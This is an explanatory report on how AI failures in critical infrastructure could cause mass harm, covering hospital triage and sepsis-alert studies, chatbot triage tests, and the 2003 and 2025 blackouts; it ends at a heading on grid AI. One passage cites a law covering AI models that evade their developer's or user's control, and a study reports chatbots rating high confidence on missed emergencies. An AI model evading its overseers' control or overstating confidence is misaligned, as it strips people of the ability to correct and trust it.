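# How AI failures in hospitals, power grids, financial markets and nuclear early warning could cause mass harm

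## What counts as a catastrophic AI failure in critical infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would seriously damage public health, safety, the economy or national security, such as hospitals, power grids, water supply and payment networks. Their operators have used artificial intelligence (AI) for years, at first mostly to forecast and to spot anomalies. AI now also helps decide which patient a doctor sees first, how grid operators dispatch electricity, what funds buy and sell, and how military officers read warning data. Many of its mistakes do little damage. A catastrophic failure is the rare case in which an AI system in ordinary use, with no attacker involved, contributes to harm on the scale of a disaster.

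### Which systems, and how much harm

The most commonly cited US legal definition of critical infrastructure, which Congress passed in 2001, covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose incapacity or destruction would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. That wording is still law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), and US agencies divide critical infrastructure into 16 sectors. Military early warning has no sector of its own, though it plainly fits the definition.

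Defining critical infrastructure by its assets proved difficult. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked states to nominate critical assets, and its database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. Officials have since partly shifted to defining it by function, with the aim of keeping services such as electricity and wastewater treatment running even when individual parts fail. This approach suits AI better because a copy of a forecasting model is easy to replace, and the model becomes critical only when it causes a function to stop or run incorrectly.

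There is less agreement on how much harm makes a catastrophe. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act counts a single death as a "serious incident", along with any serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's law on the most powerful AI models, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a higher threshold for "catastrophic risk", which requires that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than a billion dollars of property. The law also counts only incidents in which a very large model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. It would not cover a small hospital model that delayed treatment for thousands of patients.

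British planners grade national emergencies from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts a national power outage in the top grade and rates its likelihood as low. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reported that, in an earlier edition, the top grade meant more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage.

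The most useful test for this report sets no numerical threshold. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), defines an "AI disaster" as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. This report uses "mass harm" in roughly that sense, with the British figures as a guide to size. Small incidents can also add up to a serious one, according to the same paper. If a model harmed one patient in each of a thousand hospitals, the toll could match that of a large accident, yet there might never be an event that anyone would call a disaster, and California's single-incident wording would not cover it.

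### What the word "AI" covers

AI is a loose term, and this report has to use it broadly because much of the software in question is nothing like a chatbot. US law defines AI as any system that uses machine and human inputs to make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. At least five kinds of software fit this definition.

Prediction models estimate something unknown, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or a patient's chance of getting worse overnight. Optimisers search for the plan that scores best on a stated measure within stated limits. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result, and gradually repeats the actions with higher rewards more often. Large language models produce text in response to text, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. An AI agent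 is software that uses an AI model to carry out a series of actions by itself, such as reading a fault report, ordering the spare part and rescheduling the repair crew.

So far, infrastructure companies have mostly used older kinds of AI. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they have long used prediction and anomaly detection, and that generative AI is the recent change. US agencies collected more than 150 uses of AI across the 16 critical infrastructure sectors in early 2024. Predictive AI was the most common type, and most of it supported tasks that were already partly automated, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. Those findings are now dated. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, describe AI as becoming essential to managing the energy grid, transport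 safety and communications (on which AI itself depends), and they expect it to leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse course.

### Attacks on one side, failures on the other

DHS built its 2024 guidelines for infrastructure owners on a division of AI risk into three categories. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS, had drawn it up in December 2023, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, sets out the wording:

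- Attacks using AI: someone uses AI to plan, automate or scale up an attack on infrastructure, for example by tricking staff into revealing sensitive information.
- Attacks targeting AI systems: someone manipulates an AI system that supports infrastructure so that it acts harmfully.
- Failures in AI design and implementation: shortcomings in how people planned, built or ran the AI cause malfunctions or unintended behaviour.

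The rest of this report covers failures in design and implementation, in a slightly broad sense. Perset and Aranda count harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system. Including "use" is important because a hospital can apply a sound model to patients it was never meant for. The distinction between failures and attacks is also imperfect. If a controller acts on a false pressure reading, the pipe bursts whether a saboteur or a corroded wire produced the reading, so engineers can sometimes learn about accidents from research on attacks.

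Federal agencies found these categories easier to name than to measure. GAO examined 17 risk assessments that agencies had submitted by January 2024, and none combined the probability of an event with the size of the harm to give a level of risk. The agencies had been given only 90 days to prepare the assessments.

### How much the machine does alone

The same model can be harmless or dangerous depending on what stands between its output and the physical or financial world. For example, software that predicts water demand in a town might show its forecast to an operator, who decides how to run the pumps. This is decision support, in which an AI system advises a person, who then acts. The software might instead draw up a pump schedule and wait for the operator to approve it. Or it might set the pump speeds itself every few seconds. This is closed-loop control, in which the output changes the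 physical or financial system without a person approving each action.

These labels are very roughly in order of increasing danger, but they can mislead. An operator who has to approve 200 actions an hour is probably not examining many of them, so the arrangement is closer to closed-loop control than its designers intended. Decision support can also do harm by failing to issue a warning, because people may not know they need to act. The danger is better judged by how long the output takes to have an effect, and whether anyone has the information and authority to stop it in that time.

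Engineers use a standard framework, the Purdue model, to locate such systems in a plant or utility. It divides an industrial network into levels, from the equipment at the bottom to the company's office computers at the top. The lower levels hold operational technology, the computers that monitor and run physical processes. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine security agencies in seven countries, classifies established and potential uses of AI by Purdue level.

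| Purdue level | What is there | Examples of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Controllers for a single process | Small prediction models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operator screens for one process or line | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
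| 3 | Monitoring and records for a whole site | Forecasts of maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and company networks | Language models and agents for office work, analysis of operational data |

AI performs closed-loop control mainly at level 1, through small, narrow models. At levels 2 and 3, it mostly supports decisions. Language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the operational network. CISA and its partners think language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, and they advise owners to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop. These divisions are changing, however, because equipment makers increasingly build AI into the devices they sell, including models that predict a grid's frequency.

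The Purdue model, which groups systems by their distance from physical machinery, describes factories and utilities and fits other sectors poorly. A trading algorithm runs entirely on systems that would be classed as business systems under the model, yet it can exercise closed-loop control, placing trades and reacting to the results without human approval. Software that ranks patients controls no machinery, but its errors can still harm them. Distance from machinery is therefore a poor measure of how much damage an AI system could do.

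### The mechanisms that recur

Some ways of going wrong turn up in every sector. The examples below are invented and deliberately small.

- A proxy objective is the measurable quantity a system optimises in place of what its owners want. A clinic wants healthier patients, and its software minimises the average waiting time.
- Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets in use. A forecast fitted to ten mild winters has to cope with a record freeze.
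- Missed events and false alarms are the two errors a detector can make, and a more sensitive setting usually buys fewer misses with more alarms. A leak detector tuned to catch every leak also goes off whenever someone opens a hydrant.
- The base rate is how often an event occurs at all, before anyone considers an alarm. If a real fault occurs in one hour out of 10,000, a detector that catches 99% of faults and wrongly alarms in 1% of normal hours gives about 100 false alarms for every true one.
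- In a feedback loop, a system's output changes the data it later receives. A model sends inspectors to the pipes it rates worst, they find faults there because they looked there, and the next version rates those pipes worse still.
- Tight coupling is a link between parts so fast or direct that there is little time to intervene. Two pumps on one main react to each other every second, while the operator's screen refreshes every thirty.
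- A common-cause failure is the failure of several supposedly separate parts for one shared reason. Three utilities buy monitoring from three vendors, all three products run on the same underlying model, and one bad update disables them together.
- Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without enough checking. A technician skips the evening round of the gauges because the screen shows no alert.

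CISA and its partners list several of these mechanisms as known risks for operational technology, including models that grow less accurate as production processes change, alarm errors that distract operators and lead to further human error, and staff who lose the skill of running equipment by hand. They also warn that tighter coupling of actions raises the risk of a cascade, in which each failure overloads or misleads the next part and makes it fail too. The mechanisms do more harm in combination. For example, frequent false alarms teach operators to ignore the detector, and ignoring a true alarm has the same effect as the detector missing the event.

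### Doing the job as specified and still causing a disaster

An AI system can cause a catastrophic failure without a bug. Suppose a water company installs closed-loop software to cut its electricity bill and requires it to keep the storage tank at least 30% full. The software learns to let the tank run down through the evening and refill it after midnight, when power is cheap. It stays within the limit every night and saves a lot of money. Then a large fire starts at eleven in the evening, the fire engines draw the tank down within the hour, and the pressure fails across the district, including at the hospital. Every component worked, and the software met its specification. But the town needed a reserve for emergencies, which the old operators had always kept out of habit and nobody had written down.

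Safety engineers would call the nearly empty tank a hazard, a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions. On most nights there is no fire and nobody notices the hazard, so a good record is little evidence that the system is safe. The OECD paper uses "AI hazard" a bit differently, for events and circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident, including near misses. Perset and Aranda also place hazards in the design, training and operating context, as well as in the model itself. The water company could have tested its software against the specification for months and found nothing, because the fault was in the specification.

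Average performance can also hide a disaster when errors cluster. Suppose a model makes 100,000 decisions a year and its contract allows 1% of them to be wrong. If the errors fall at random, there are about three a day, and staff can probably catch or absorb them. But the model would still meet its contract if a storm or a market panic pushed every input outside the training data at once and all 1,000 errors fell on the same afternoon, when the staff who normally correct them are busiest.

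For this reason, engineers want a fallback as well as an accurate model. A fallback is a simpler automatic or manual way of working that takes over when the AI is wrong or unavailable, and CISA and its partners recommend one for any process that AI runs. In some industries, engineers also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for the water company's software would have had to state the tank's purpose.

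## How could a hospital triage or allocation system harm many patients unnoticed?

Hospitals rarely have enough staff, beds or donated organs to treat everyone at once, so they rank patients. Software increasingly helps with the ranking, mostly by advising the staff who decide. A patient it ranks too low waits longer than they should. If they then get worse or die, the illness looks like the whole cause, so nobody connects their delay with other patients' delays.

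### How patient data become a rank or an alarm

In an emergency department, a nurse usually triages patients, or sorts them by urgency, soon after they arrive. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a US tool that helps with this. It uses the patient's age, vital signs, main complaint and other details to estimate the probability of three outcomes: critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery, and admission. It then applies preset thresholds to these probabilities to recommend a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. It recommends level 1 or 2 for patients with a high enough risk of critical care or emergency surgery, and sorts the rest into levels 3 to 5 by their probability of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation and the reasons for it within seconds, and can choose a different level.

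Deterioration alerts cover patients who are already receiving care. The most heavily studied one, from Epic Systems, looks for early signs of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic's record-keeping software had 42% of the US acute care market in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers four health systems where the sepsis model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold.

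An allocation score ranks patients for something scarce, such as a donated liver. Moving one patient up the list moves another down, so an error that favours one group disadvantages another.

The designers of any of these tools have to choose what to predict, and a bad choice can harm patients even if the predictions are accurate.

### Ranking by the wrong quantity

Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published the standard medical example of a harmful proxy objective in *Science* in 2019. US health systems were using a commercial algorithm to pick patients for extra help with complex illnesses, ranking them by the predicted cost of their care. Cost is easy to measure and tends to rise with illness. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients got lower scores and fewer of them qualified for help. Anyone who checked only how well the software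 predicted cost would have found little wrong with it.

The UK's liver transplant system uses a measure that sounds much closer to what everyone wants. Since March 2018, it has offered livers from donors after brain death to patients on a national list in order of net life-years gained, which is expected survival with a transplant minus expected survival without one. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation that compared this approach with ranking by need, ranking by utility and the older system, in which each transplant unit allocated its own livers. In the simulation, ranking by net life-years gained reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the population the most life-years.

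A score has to count life-years over some period, and the length of that period can decide who gets a liver. In an invented example, a score counts only the next five years. A 30-year-old would live two more years without a transplant and 40 with one. A 60-year-old would live one more year without a transplant and 15 with one. Over a lifetime, the younger patient gains 38 years and the older patient gains 14. But within the five-year window, the younger patient gains only three years and the older patient gains four, so the score ranks the older patient first. Britain's liver allocation score also uses a five-year window, and doctors and researchers have criticised it for ranking some younger patients too low.

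Liver cancer raises a similar problem. A patient with cancer may have a liver that still works fairly well, so a model can predict that they would survive reasonably well without a transplant and gain little from one. Some of these patients may lose their chance of a transplant if the tumour grows while they wait. But *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* argues for putting patients with and without this cancer, the most common liver cancer, on one benefit scale, and reports that under US rules the cancer patients do better than others on waiting time, transplant rates and death rates. A lower rank for cancer patients might therefore be a flaw in the score or an intended correction, and we can't tell which from the ranking alone. A surgeon would have trouble noticing either, because every liver still goes to someone who needs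 it. Hospitals would need national data, broken down by age and diagnosis, to see which patients are going without.

### The patients whom an alert misses

Researchers usually grade a prediction model by its AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that the model scored a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

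In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They measured an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert on almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

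Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to what Epic had trained the model to predict. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at about the time they recognised it. Such predictions are least useful for patients whose sepsis the staff have not yet spotted, who most need an alert. Singh said only that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently, not that Epic had made a mistake in its analysis.

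The 2021 result no longer applies to many hospitals, because Epic released a redesigned model in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested the new model on 227,091 visits and measured AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, better than the old model at every site. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

A 2026 meta-analysis of Epic's tools found worse results, mainly because it covers older models. Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York health system, pooled 22 outside studies covering 2.3 million patients, and TechTarget reports that the sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65. None of the other Epic tools averaged above 0.79. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first generation of models, and it pointed to the results from Wong and colleagues. That is a fair answer on sepsis. The sepsis results also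 varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the first model in outside tests, so it did worse than chance in at least one of them.

Even the new model's AUC is a poor guide to how many patients it misses, because that depends on the threshold for flagging a patient. To make the sites comparable, Wong and colleagues set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of the visits analysed involved sepsis. For every 10,000 visits there, about 410 patients had sepsis, and the model flagged 246 of them in advance and missed 164. It also flagged about 1,600 patients who did not have sepsis.

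The analysis left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic considers the scores unreliable at that stage. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they had been included, the model would have flagged only about 42% of cases in advance, although doctors may well recognise many patients who arrive that ill.

The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more patients, and no software test would have found a bug. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in mortality.

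Some missed cases never enter the statistics. Wong and colleagues, like many researchers who work from electronic records, counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If neither the model nor the staff ever recognized a patient's sepsis, the data would show a patient without sepsis and a model that was correct in giving no alert. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the tests and drugs that later count as evidence of sepsis, which Wong and colleagues acknowledge could have inflated the model's measured accuracy. They found no change in recorded sepsis rates after the hospitals switched models, which makes a large effect less likely, but the hospitals had already been using the old model's alerts for years.

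### AI at the triage desk

The evidence on emergency department triage is more encouraging, though much of it comes from tests on past records. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies and pooled four that had predicted which adults would deteriorate or need critical care. The average AUC was 0.874. They also estimated that, for every 10,000 visits, AI might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms. These estimates depend on assumed thresholds and base rates. Ashour and El-Banna warn that a good AUC does not establish that patients do better.

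In *NEJM AI*, a medical journal, Taylor and colleagues studied 174,648 visits at three sites where AI was in real use. According to iatroX, a medical website that gives their main figures, the share of critical-care patients whom triage identified rose from 78.8% to 83.1% after the departments introduced AI advice. The miss rate therefore fell by about a fifth, from 21.2% to 16.9%. The median time from arrival to a first care area fell from 12 minutes to 8. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026) rated the evidence as "good", the second level on the scale it used. The study shows an association, and other changes at the same hospitals could account for some of the improvement. Taylor also co-wrote the paper by Levin and colleagues with three researchers from Danaher, a diagnostics company, so a replication by people with no commercial ties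 would be useful.

If AI advice can lower the miss rate by four points, a worse version could presumably raise it by as much. One possible cause is the way staff describe patients. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes an experiment in which Philip Jarrett and colleagues used real records from two US emergency departments. They paired patients who had seemed equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated, and asked three open-source language models which to prioritise. With neutral notes, the models picked the right patient at a rate well above chance. The researchers then added details to the notes, such as a psychiatric history or frequent visits to the emergency department.

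*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that, across 221,556 comparisons, the label "frequent visitor" turned a model's choice away from the patient who later deteriorated in up to 9.4% of cases. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising phrases caused harmful shifts more often than neutral phrases for the same facts, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

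The experiment compared pairs of patients, not full waiting rooms, and no hospital was using these models to treat them. The percentages are also the worst results, and the models differed considerably. But the finding weakens the common reassurance that a nurse can overrule the software. Staff often take the same patients less seriously, so a nurse who reads the same note may agree with the model's mistake. The errors would also affect the same people repeatedly, because the label stays in their records.

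### When patients ask a chatbot first

Many people now get triage advice from a chatbot before they reach a hospital, and no nurse checks it first. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service within its chatbot, in January 2026 and within weeks reported about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 medical cases and gave ChatGPT Health 16 variations of each, producing 960 responses. The variations changed details such as the patient's race or whether a relative had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of care, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. In clear emergencies, it chose too low a level, an error called under-triage,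 in 33 of 64 responses (52%).

That figure rests on only four of the 60 cases, which covered two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. There was no under-triage in 128 further responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis. The explanations in the asthma cases are still worrying. ChatGPT Health pointed out a blood result that suggested the patient was not breathing well enough, then played it down, partly because he could still speak in full sentences.

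The main criticism is that the test forced the service to answer with a single letter and forbade it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the original cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the four emergency cases, the rate of under-triage changed with the format:

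| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original test prompt | Letter, with explanation | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

In the free-text answers, the graders had placed every error in the second most urgent category, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Often the actual advice was to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a home test came back high. A physician who reviewed 23 sampled answers rated 20 of them safe and did not agree that the asthma cases had to count as emergencies.

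Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in their region, so the original result for that product stands. But 52% is a poor estimate of how often such services miss emergencies in general. The retest also does not show that chatbots are safe. People at home normally get free-text answers, and conditional advice is safe only if they have a glucose meter, use it and come back.

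Other tests of chatbots find lower but still substantial rates of under-triage. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a benchmark of breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The models' confidence ratings are not much use for catching these errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots missed 23 emergencies and rated their confidence as high in all 23, as they did for 95.6% of all answers that came with a rating.

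One alternative is a model that gives a probability for each triage category and refers the cases it cannot settle for further assessment. In *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, Bontrup (2026) tested 16 such models. With a 5% error margin, the best could decide whether about half of users had an emergency from early information alone. The other half would still need a full assessment, and Bontrup advises against replacing existing triage software with these models.

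Tests on written cases probably overstate how accurate all these systems are, because real users leave things out. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues in which a language model gave accurate advice on its own, but accuracy dropped sharply when members of the public supplied the information. Some typed in too little, and others misread the answer.

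There is little evidence that AI triage has injured patients. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates between 2% and 17.2%, and no study in it reported serious harm that it attributed to AI triage. However, the rates came from samples of 126 to 877 assessments. Even if researchers had followed up all 877 and found no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 290, which would mean thousands of people for a tool with millions of users. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that regulators may need to require safety tests before launch, as they do for medical devices.

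### One bad update in 500 hospitals

The numbers in this example are invented, but the scale is realistic because 731 hospitals already use one version of Epic's sepsis model. Suppose a vendor sends an update of its triage software to 500 hospitals. Each has 150 emergency visits a day, and 1% of those patients are critically ill. The update raises the share of critically ill patients that triage misses from 20% to 25%.

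| | One hospital | All 500 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits a day | 150 | 75,000 |
| Critical patients a day | 1.5 | 750 |
| Missed before the update | 0.3 a day | 150 a day |
| Missed after the update | 0.375 a day | 187.5 a day |
| Extra missed patients | One every 13 days | About 37 a day |

In a typical month, one hospital would see 45 critical patients and miss about 11 of them instead of 9. Chance alone often moves that number by two or three, so a manager looking at the monthly figures would have no reason to worry. The hospital would need about nine months of data, covering about 420 critical patients, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a standard statistical test (one-sided, at the 5% level). By then, the 500 hospitals together would have missed more than 10,000 extra patients.

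Together, the 500 hospitals would see 420 critical patients in about 13 hours, but they would have to pool their data to detect the harm that soon. Each hospital would also have to know which patients it had missed, and a patient who went home and died, or went to a different hospital, may never appear in its records. An update that crashes computers, as CrowdStrike's did in July 2024, is much easier to notice. That crash was caused by an ordinary software fault, not an AI error.

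Most of the extra patients would probably survive, because a nurse or doctor would realise within an hour or two how ill they were. But if one in 20 of the nearly 13,700 extra patients a year died because of the delay, that would be about 680 deaths. These hospitals would handle roughly a fifth of all US emergency visits, a total that Levin and colleagues put at more than 145 million a year.

A pandemic could cause far more misses in a few weeks, without any update. Suppose a new virus leaves patients with a normal pulse and able to talk, until some of them collapse a few hours later. The model learned from earlier years, when patients with those signs nearly always went home, so it places them at level 4. This is distribution shift, and it would affect every hospital using the same model at once. If visits rose to 250 a day at each hospital, 5% of patients were critical and the miss rate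 reached 40%, triage would miss 2,500 critical patients a day across the 500 hospitals, compared with 1,250 at the old miss rate of 20%. Hospitals would also find the problem harder to spot, because people expect deaths to rise in a pandemic, and the staff who might have questioned the rankings would have less time for each patient.

Language models may cope better with such a shift. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found that they held up better than conventional machine learning when the patient population changed or data were missing. One study in the primary care review found that an automated triage tool shortened the time to appropriate care during a COVID-19 surge. But 53% of the patients it classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department in the next 48 hours. They may have ignored the advice, or the tool may have been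 too cautious. A hospital would need to follow up with them to find out.

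## Could AI control cause a large blackout?

A power grid can collapse in under a minute, and AI could contribute to such a collapse. In 2026 it probably couldn't cause a large blackout alone, because most AI on the transmission grid (the high-voltage network that links power stations and cities) only advises people, and several older layers of protection are meant to keep a bad decision from causing a blackout. Those layers have failed before, though, in accidents that didn't involve AI.

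### How a grid stays up

Power lines store almost no energy, so generators have to produce as much electricity as customers use at every moment. Any imbalance changes the grid's frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes per second. The target is 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. When demand exceeds supply, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency falls; it rises when supply exceeds demand. Power plants automatically adjust their output within seconds to correct small imbalances. If the frequency keeps falling, automatic equipment cuts off blocks of customers (load shedding), starting at 49 Hz in continental Europe.

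Frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid, but voltage, the electrical pressure that drives the current, varies from place to place. It depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the lines and the equipment connected to them without doing useful work. A high-voltage line produces reactive power when it is lightly loaded, which raises the voltage, and absorbs it when heavily loaded. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb a surplus. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so a surplus in southern Spain has to be absorbed there.

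Operators also follow the "N-1" rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Take two parallel lines that can each carry 1,000 megawatts (MW). If each carries 600 MW and one fails, the other has to take 1,200 MW and overloads. Operators who follow the rule would limit each line to 500 MW, leaving half the capacity idle on every normal day, whereas software that only minimised cost would use that capacity.

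Protective relays, the fastest layer, measure current, voltage or frequency and open a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second if the reading crosses a preset limit. Nobody approves each action, so grids had closed-loop control long before they had AI. A relay protects the equipment next to it, but disconnecting that equipment can make things worse elsewhere on the grid. In a cascade, power shifts from a disconnected line to neighbouring lines, which overload, and their relays disconnect them too.

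### Two blackouts without AI

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. A joint US-Canadian task force traced the blackout's start to FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. Soon after 2:14 pm, a bug froze the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room. No AI was involved. The operators' screens still showed the grid, but no new alarms appeared, and nobody told them that the alarms had stopped.

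Between 3:05 and 3:41 pm, three major lines sagged into overgrown trees and shut down, though each was carrying less than its rated load. Neighbouring companies phoned to report trouble, but the operators saw no alarms and didn't grasp how serious it was. The regional grid coordinator's own software for spotting such problems was not working for much of the afternoon, partly because an engineer had turned off its automatic runs to fix a fault and forgotten to turn them back on. Power moved onto smaller lines, which failed one after another. Just before 4:06 pm, a relay on another major line responded to heavy current and low voltage as if there were a short circuit, and opened the line. The failures then spread from Ohio through Michigan, Ontario and New York in about seven minutes.

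The task force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that last line opened could have prevented the wider blackout. The operators had about an hour to do this after the first major line failed, and the only obstacle was that they didn't know it was necessary.

Spanish operators in 2025 had the opposite problem. They knew the voltage was unstable, but the grid collapsed too fast for them to respond. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, is the main account, and it describes no failure of AI either. Voltage in Spain began to vary noticeably at about 10:30 on 28 April. Shortly after noon, power began to swing back and forth across the grid, and Spanish and French operators damped the swings by following an agreed protocol. This left lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage,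 though it was still within the permitted range. Staff had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which lower voltage, when the swings pulled the voltage down, and the reactors had to be reconnected by hand. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 MW disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
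| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal drop out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are open |
| 12:33:29 | Total blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal |

The last time in the table comes from Digital Substation, a trade publication, which says the whole cascade took about 90 seconds. That presumably counts from the first small disconnections at 12:32, because the steps in the table took only 32 seconds. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal lost 5,900 MW. Full restoration took about 16 hours in Spain and about 12 hours in Portugal.

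Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and triggered the next generator's relay. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt (kV) network to run at up to 435 kV, but generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, Meyer-Tien notes in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. This left little or no margin. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional plants did less to control the voltage than the rules required. According to Digital Substation, at least ten of the disconnections broke the applicable requirements, often because relays had the wrong settings.

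Load shedding, which cuts off customers when there is too little generation, started in both countries but failed. The grid was short of generation by then, but cutting off customers also reduces the load on power lines, which pushes the voltage even higher.

The operators' calculations had shown beforehand that the grid met the N-1 rule, which guards against the loss of any one element. But hundreds of generators shared the same weakness that day, and calculations that removed one element at a time would not have revealed this common-cause failure.

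### What a learned controller would have learned

According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, no earlier blackout in the continental European grid had involved a cascade of generator disconnections with rising voltage. A controller trained on that grid's history up to 27 April 2025 would have had no example of this. It would have had years of data in which high but permitted voltages did no harm, and more of the same data would only have reinforced the wrong lesson that such voltages are safe.

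Developers usually make up for the lack of real disasters by training controllers in a simulator, but a simulator includes only what its makers know about. In Spain, some relays did not follow the rules, and local network companies could not see in real time what solar installations below 1 MW were producing. If the modellers had assumed that every generator obeyed the grid code, a controller could have practised on millions of simulated days without encountering this cascade. It might also have learned to treat load shedding as a dependable last resort.

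Experienced engineers with conventional software missed the danger too, so this is a weak argument for people over machines. Part of the remedy is more automation. The expert panel wants generators to adjust reactive power automatically as the voltage changes, and faster equipment might have done what staff had no time to do by hand. pv magazine reports that operators also had no live view of the gap between the reactive power they needed and what generators were supplying. A model that estimated this gap could help operators make decisions. For the control itself, a simple regulator that absorbs more reactive power as voltage rises seems better than a learned one, because engineers can predict how it will respond to a voltage nobody has seen before.

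### What AI does on the grid in 2026

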